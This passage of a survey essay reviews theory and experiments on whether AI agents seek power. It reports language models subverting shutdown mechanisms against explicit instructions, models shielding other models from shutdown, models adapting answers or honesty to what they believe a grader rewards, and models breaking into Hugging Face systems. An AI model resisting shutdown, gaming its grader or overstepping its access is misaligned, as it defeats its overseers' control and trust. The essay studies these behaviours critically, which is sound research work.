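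Gallow suspects that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want some arbitrary thing. He still grants the assumption that the AI's desires are drawn at random, because Bostrom's argument is supposed to work for an agent whose desires we know nothing about.

For any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Let $P_A(W)$ be the probability of world $W$ if she chooses act $A$, and let $D(W)$ be how much she wants that world. Her expected utility for $A$ exceeds her expected utility for $B$ by

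$$\sum_W \bigl(P_A(W)-P_B(W)\bigr)\,D(W).$$

The weights in this sum add up to zero, so the common mean cancels and the result is as likely to be positive as negative.

With three or more acts, the odds can become uneven. Gallow assumes here that desires follow a normal distribution and that no two acts can lead to the same world, because a world includes a record of what Sia did. Across random desires, the standard deviation of her expected utility for $A$ is then proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$. The expected utilities of acts with more certain results therefore vary more, and are more often the highest. If one act has a certain outcome, another is a coin flip between two outcomes, and a third gives four outcomes equal chances, Sia chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%, respectively.

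The first of the three tendencies Gallow finds is a bias towards leaving less to chance. This bias doesn't obviously favor gaining resources or intelligence. For instance, if Sia enhances her own mind, she may find it harder to foresee what she will do next.

Sia also tends to keep her current desires. Suppose she can either choose freely between two prizes or first change her desires in a way that will make her take the first prize. If she keeps her desires, she gets the better of two worlds, judged by those desires. If she changes them, she gets a third world. When the values of the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability two thirds. Gallow considers keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of convergent means. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this, arguing that instrumental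 rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Finally, Sia tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, she waits 80% of the time, because any of the five is equally likely to be her favorite. This closely resembles Turner and colleagues' result, and it limits what one can conclude from the even odds between two acts. If there are a hundred complete plans, each equally likely to be the best, and 99 of them begin with acquiring more computers, Sia will almost certainly start by acquiring computers, even though any two plans have even odds against each other.

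So much depends on whether resources and survival open up more plans in the given situation. Gallow thinks this varies, and gives an example in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, random desires make her more likely to play at the start, because playing can lead to further choices even though it may also kill her.

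Gallow also distinguishes "more likely" from "likely". Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He concludes that the three tendencies give some reason to worry but don't make catastrophe the default outcome. In an online exchange about a draft, Gallow told a critic that the objection should be to how he assigned probabilities to desires, and asked which distribution would be better. He seems right to me about where to object, though a trained system would need a distribution based on its training.

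### Tarsney's ways of ranking power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a version of the thesis that Gallow mostly rejects. Like Gallow, Tarsney gives an agent random utilities and assumes it maximizes expected utility, but he doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. He requires only that permuting the utilities never changes their probability, that the distribution rules out no region of possible utilities, and that the agent almost surely cares about something.

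The agent moves through a finite decision tree with at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy gives it a *lottery*, meaning a probability for each outcome, and its power depends on which lotteries it can choose from. Tarsney compares two positions in four ways:

| What the stronger position offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery in the weaker one, and more | More likely to pick the stronger |
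| Room to improve on every lottery in the weaker one, in every direction | Almost certain to pick the stronger |
| A relabeled copy of the weaker one, and more | At least as likely to pick the stronger |
| A relabeled copy, with room to improve in every direction | More likely to pick the stronger |

Survival fits the first row if a living agent can, by doing nothing, bring about whatever would have happened after its death. Money or computing power may come close to the second row if it raises the chance of success at any goal. In the third row, which resembles Turner and colleagues' theorem, an extra option may make no difference. Suppose one path gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and another lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second path contains a relabeled copy of the first plus an extra lottery, but the agent prefers that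 path exactly when outcome 2 is better than outcome 1, which is half the time.

Gallow had warned that defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up makes it trivially true that power is valuable. Tarsney admits that the proofs for the first two rows are elementary but thinks they still matter, because an agent that gains from a more powerful position may make sacrifices or take risks to reach it.

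The bigger limitation is that many pairs of positions can't be ranked at all. Take four outcomes and two kinds of control. The agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. Which is better depends on what the agent is like:

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
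| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If utilities are independent and uniform, the options are equally likely to be chosen. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict choices for every distribution he allows. Real choices usually involve giving up one kind of control for another, so he expects the rankings in the first two rows to apply to them rarely, if ever. The other two rankings cover more cases, but not all.

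He makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer can do better than that, and coming close is nearly as good. How much an agent would risk for it depends on what it already has. Suppose there are ten outcomes with independent uniform utilities, and a failed bid for power leads to the agent's worst outcome. If the alternative is a single outcome the agent can't influence, the bid is the better choice on average when its chance of success is above 50%. If the agent can already choose among three outcomes, the chance has to be above about 81%.

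Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict little in a world with many powerful actors, where trying to gain power is risky and closes off other good options. He expects it to predict more if some AI agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Even then, power for one agent need not mean less for others. In his example, each member of a group ordering pizza has absolute power over the toppings, because the others would accept any suggestion. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

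### How much is enough?

Bostrom argues that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what "promote" means here. If it means making the goal more likely, the claim needs a baseline for comparison, and Sharadin argues that this baseline has to be some other specific action.

Acquiring extreme resources is more useful than acquiring none for almost any goal, but an agent will rarely face only those two options. It is often no more useful than acquiring a moderate amount. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. One could object that success is never quite certain, so a maximizer might still use the extra money to make it slightly more likely. That works only if getting the money has no downside, and for an urgent errand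 the delay alone could outweigh the gain.

### Where the four agree and disagree

All four think that a means can be useful for many goals without agents being likely to pursue it to catastrophic lengths, and that showing they are likely to do so requires assumptions about what the agents want. None of the four claims that advanced AI will be safe. Tarsney says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

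Gallow and Thorstad disagree with Turner and colleagues about dead ends less than their conclusions suggest. If Sia cares about the whole path she follows over three moves in the eight-state environment, she can choose among three paths on the left, four on the right and one that begins with shutdown. When her desires about these paths are drawn independently from the same distribution, shutdown is best one time in eight. Gallow's method thus gives Sia a stronger tendency to avoid shutdown here than Turner and colleagues' model does with uniform rewards. But Gallow and Thorstad doubt that taking control from people resembles avoiding a dead end. Taking control might remove threats to the agent's plans, but it might also be risky and remove opportunities.

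The sharpest conflict, between Sharadin and Tarsney, comes from the different goals they consider. Tarsney's random agents usually care about every difference between outcomes, so they nearly always have more to gain from control. Sharadin's shopper only wants gum and can already get it. If a dollar gives the shopper a 99% chance of getting the gum, absolute power could add only one percentage point, so a bid for power wouldn't be worth even a 2% risk of going without.

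## Power-seeking and shutdown tests on trained language models

Researchers can also test trained models directly, without asking which goals an agent is likely to have. Most recent tests use language models, which now work as agents. These tests can show how closely trained models match the behavior one would expect from the theorems, and sometimes why. They can't confirm or refute a theorem, because nobody can compute the optimal policy for a language model's training reward.

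### Comparing models by how they were trained

If reward maximization leads to power-seeking, models with more reinforcement learning should show more of it. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) tests this by comparing models trained directly on task rewards, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback. It reports cases in which a model told to make money pursued goals like copying itself.

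Models trained on human feedback are a weak control group for this kind of comparison, because that training is usually reinforcement learning too, with a reward from a model of people's ratings. Models trained on task rewards also tend to write out long chains of reasoning before they act, so they may be better at producing unusual plans. The training data for all of these models includes a lot of fiction and commentary about AI systems that copy themselves, so a model may be imitating that text. The study tests behavior in situations that training probably didn't cover, but it can't separate the effects of the reward, the reasoning and the training text. Comparing successive versions of a single model during its training would be a better-controlled test.

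### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, ran the best-known shutdown tests on language models. It published early results in 2025. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model worked through a series of simple questions. Partway through, it was told that requesting the next question would trigger a shutdown. A trial counted as resistance if the model still answered later questions.

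Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. The highest rate under an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of 96% to 98%. An interval that narrow implies roughly a thousand trials, so chance can't explain the result. But the rates differed greatly between models and changed with the strength, clarity and position of the instruction. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

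Given the same prompt and situation, an optimal policy would resist shutdown every time or never, unless the two options were exactly tied. If the reward depended only on the number of questions answered, moving an instruction from one part of the prompt to another would make no difference. The resistance rates look more like the output of a system that weighs conflicting instructions inconsistently.

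*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a brief investigation by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team read the model's reasoning in Palisade's environment and found that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

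This is good evidence about Gemini in that environment, since one added sentence should not remove a strong drive to survive, but it doesn't settle the question for every model. Palisade had also tried firmer wordings, the firmest of which put allowing shutdown above any other instruction. Clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but often did not eliminate it. The original wording wasn't very ambiguous either. Someone asked to finish a crossword, but to hand over the newspaper if anybody wants it, is unlikely to think they should hide the newspaper.

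Part of the dispute is about what would count as self-preservation. A model may resist shutdown because it would be unable to finish its task, or because reinforcement learning has given it a tendency to keep itself running whatever its task. Palisade's results are what we would expect if models resisted only to finish their tasks. But that is still instrumental convergence, since it is the reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom described, applied to a goal that came from the prompt. An experiment that gave a model a goal through fine-tuning, and then tested it without any conflicting instruction, would be more informative about whether models have a tendency to keep themselves running whatever their task.

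If the prompt supplies the goal, it plays the role of the reward function in Turner and colleagues' theorem. Shutdown is a bad outcome under "Finish the questions" and the best outcome under "allowing shutdown comes first". The theorem concerns how many goals of each kind there are, but a deployed model's behavior depends on which prompts people write and how reliably the model follows them. Palisade's tests partly measured that reliability.

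Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but doubts this is evidence that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He adds that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance. He is right that resisting shutdown during a quiz is very different from resisting it in a catastrophe. Still, a model that sometimes ignores a plain instruction about shutdown when almost nothing is at stake has failed a very easy test. An average across models should also give little reassurance to anyone using the model with the 97% resistance rate.

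The tests mainly provide evidence about what determines a model's behavior in situations that training did not cover. That behavior seems to depend on both the instructions in the prompt and the habits the model already had. Training that rewarded only task completion could have produced a habit of working around obstacles, but the tests don't show this, because they compare finished models whose training differed in many ways.

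### Models that protect other models

A University of California study, which Fortune (2026) reported in April, found that models also acted to preserve one another, more often when they knew other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing patterns from human text, in which people protect loved ones and even strangers. They also suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity."

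The power-seeking theorems don't predict that a model will protect another model from shutdown. They are about an agent that loses its own options when it shuts down, and another model's shutdown removes those options only if that model was useful to the agent. Imitation of human writing explains the behavior more directly than a scenario invented to make the other model useful. The result also weakens the case for treating resistance to shutdown as a sign of reward maximization, because a model that learned from human writing to protect others could have learned to protect itself in the same way.

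### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

None of these tests shows whether a model pursues reward. Turner argued that reward is a signal that changes a network, and not necessarily its goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 pursue reward in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

Reward-seeking here means behavior that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, such as a reward model in training or a monitor after release. In one example, a user asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, while what looked like stray metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

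Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. A model can do this without seeking reward, as Turner pointed out about models that cheat on tests. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a reward-seeking model that doesn't hack. It could cheat on a programming task but chooses not to because it expects a grader to notice.

Telling a model about its grader in the prompt is a poor way to measure reward-seeking, because the model may not treat what it is told as true. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents they wrote in the style of news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The documents presented an invented fact as true.

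A single invented fact would not be enough. Suppose the documents say that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, and the model starts to use more of them. It may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have concluded that users like them, or the documents may simply have made them come to mind more easily. So the team trained two copies of each model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature $f$ and another authority prefers its opposite. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, an invented EU regulation. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce $f$ rather than its opposite:

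$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite}).$$

For example, a hypothetical model that ignores both parties and writes comprehensions 60% of the time has a gap of $60 - 60 = 0$. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points, and one that always follows the other authority has a gap of −100. Both sets of documents discuss both features, so a general tendency to write comprehensions cancels out.

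The team applied this to several checkpoints (saved versions) from one o3 training run for capabilities, without safety training. On three neutral features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small and comparatively flat. This rules out the simple explanation that later checkpoints had just become better at picking up any authority's wishes from documents.

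The same pattern appeared in two tests of honesty. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without that tool. In the other, it faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. For these tests, the documents said either that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. Which version the model believed had little effect on the early checkpoint's honesty but a large effect on the late one's. A model may therefore score well on an honesty test only because it thinks honesty is being graded.

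The team checked the measure on models with known dispositions. Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained two models to hack their rewards. For the one based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, the grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, consistent with Redwood's view that it had learned the hacking less thoroughly. The team also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, each copy favored the one it had been trained to flatter.

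This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a trained policy pursues its reward. In this run the policy increasingly did, but it followed its *beliefs* about the grader, which false documents could reverse. The result also bears on Krakovna and Kramár's assumption that every goal compatible with training is equally likely. If the grader rewards only what the designers intended, pleasing the grader and doing the intended task are both compatible with training, and the assumption gives no reason for one goal to gain on the other during training. Pleasing the grader did gain, so either the grader made mistakes that only a policy trying to please it could exploit, or training favored that goal for some other reason.

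The test doesn't meet Turner's stricter definition, under which a reward optimizer would give up completing the task to get the reward. In the coding-style tests, a model can complete the task either way. The honesty tests do involve a conflict, but the supposed reward is sometimes for completing the task. The measure also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may want to protect some other goal from being trained away, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

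### A replication that found no effect

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning. RLVR is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, such as whether an answer to a math problem is correct. The effect did not replicate.

This was one person's course project, but its code, training documents and outputs are public, unlike the o3 checkpoints. Both results may be right, since Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently and Højmark and colleagues' design doesn't imply that every kind of reinforcement learning has the same effect. Still, the failed replication is evidence against a general effect. Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, wrote a few days later that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. His example is an incident in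 which models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody would have rewarded that in training, so he attributes it to a learned pursuit of high scores that carried over to a new situation. That may be the best explanation, but it doesn't establish how much reinforcement learning, or which kind, it takes to produce such a motive.

### An equation for which traits spread

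Two groups have recently tried to answer that question with mathematics. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start with any property of a model's answers that can be scored, such as whether an answer flatters the user. Let $s$ be an answer's score for the trait, and let $T_t$ be the average score at training step $t$. An update makes some answers more likely and others less likely. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which it multiplies an answer's probability. These factors average 1, because probabilities must still add up to 1 after the update. The new average score is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$, so the change is

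$$\Delta T_t = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

A trait spreads if training, on average, makes the answers that show it more likely, even if the reward isn't defined in terms of that trait. Biologists describe this with the Price equation, which shows how natural selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next. The full equation has a second term for when an answer's score on the trait changes during the update, which can happen if the trait is a pattern inside the network rather than a property of the text.

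The equation also applies to the learner in the earlier two-action example that never tries action B. If no answer shows a trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread, however much reward it would bring. Optimal policies don't depend on what the model already does. For this reason, Geodesic, a research group, treats the model's starting point as central, and it describes a "rich-get-richer" dynamic in a toy model of reinforcement learning.

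Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a table with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality. With the same reward, a trait positively correlated with quality became more common and a negatively correlated one became rarer. They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training condition, and each condition had three runs. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time carries no information, but copying one that is right 90% of the time earns a lot of reward. After each of 100 updates, they estimated the covariance from sampled answers to 512 test questions with wrong suggestions. The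 sum of these estimates over training closely matched the measured change in how much a wrong suggestion swayed the model.

The equation is true by definition when scores are fixed, so a close match shows mainly that its terms can be estimated from a manageable number of samples. Calculating $\omega$ also requires the model after the update, so the equation can explain a change but not predict it.

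It is tempting to predict the change by replacing $\omega$ with the reward, but this can give the wrong answer. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) works out how a behavior responds at the very start of training, under idealized policy-gradient updates. It splits the behavior and the reward into components along the directions in which the network's outputs can change. If $z_k$ and $r_k$ are the components along direction $k$, then apart from a remainder that the network can't act on,

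$$\text{covariance with reward} = \sum_k z_k r_k, \qquad \text{initial response} = \sum_k \mu_k z_k r_k.$$

The number $\mu_k$ measures how easily training moves the network in direction $k$. Suppose there are two directions, with $\mu_1 = 10$ and $z_1 r_1 = -0.1$ in the first, and $\mu_2 = 1$ and $z_2 r_2 = 0.5$ in the second. The behavior's covariance with reward is $-0.1 + 0.5 = +0.4$, but its initial response to training is $10(-0.1) + 1(0.5) = -0.5$, so training at first makes the behavior rarer even though it is associated with higher reward. Even when we know exactly which behavior earns more reward, we need to know something about the network to predict which way the behavior will change.

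### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team checked it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training selects for reward-seeking, and proposes the more specific hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. One plausible reason is that working out what the grader rewards can help in many environments, while a trick learned for one task may help only in that task.

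A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. It uses the Price equation, not the model in *Physics of RL*. Suppose 10% of a model's answers begin by reasoning about the grader. Those answers are correct 80% of the time, and the rest 50% of the time. Suppose also that each update makes every correct answer 10% more likely relative to every wrong one. After one update, the share of answers that begin this way rises from 10% to about 10.26%.

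If all 300 updates go to a single task, the share of the habit of reasoning about the grader levels off at 15%, because by then nearly every answer is correct and the habit no longer brings any advantage. If the updates are divided among ten tasks instead, the habit gains a new advantage in each task, and its share reaches about 89%. This assumes that the habit carries over from each task to the next, while the success rates start again at 80% and 50%. A trick that guarantees success in one task but is useless in the other nine never gets above 18% in this calculation.

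A greater variety of tasks can also make up for a low starting share. If only 1% of answers reason about the grader at first, the same 300 updates raise the share to 42% with ten tasks and 72% with fifteen. *Physics of RL* finds the same kind of trade-off in its toy model. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when the starting probability and the diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so multiplying the diversity by some fixed factor can offset a tenfold lower starting probability.

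These models assume that reasoning about the grader is a single habit that a network carries from one task to another, which is their hardest assumption to establish. They also assume that this habit helps. If a network can already tell what a task requires, thinking about the grader may add nothing, and doing the task as intended is also a general strategy. A grader's mistakes give reward-seeking an advantage over honest work, and a better grader would reduce that advantage even if the training were just as varied.

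The hypothesis might explain why the o3 and Olmo results differ, if o3's training was more varied, but nobody has shown that this was the reason. Olmo's developers have published enough for someone to test it. One could train the same starting checkpoint several times with the same amount of compute, vary only the number of environments, and measure the grader gap at the end of each run.
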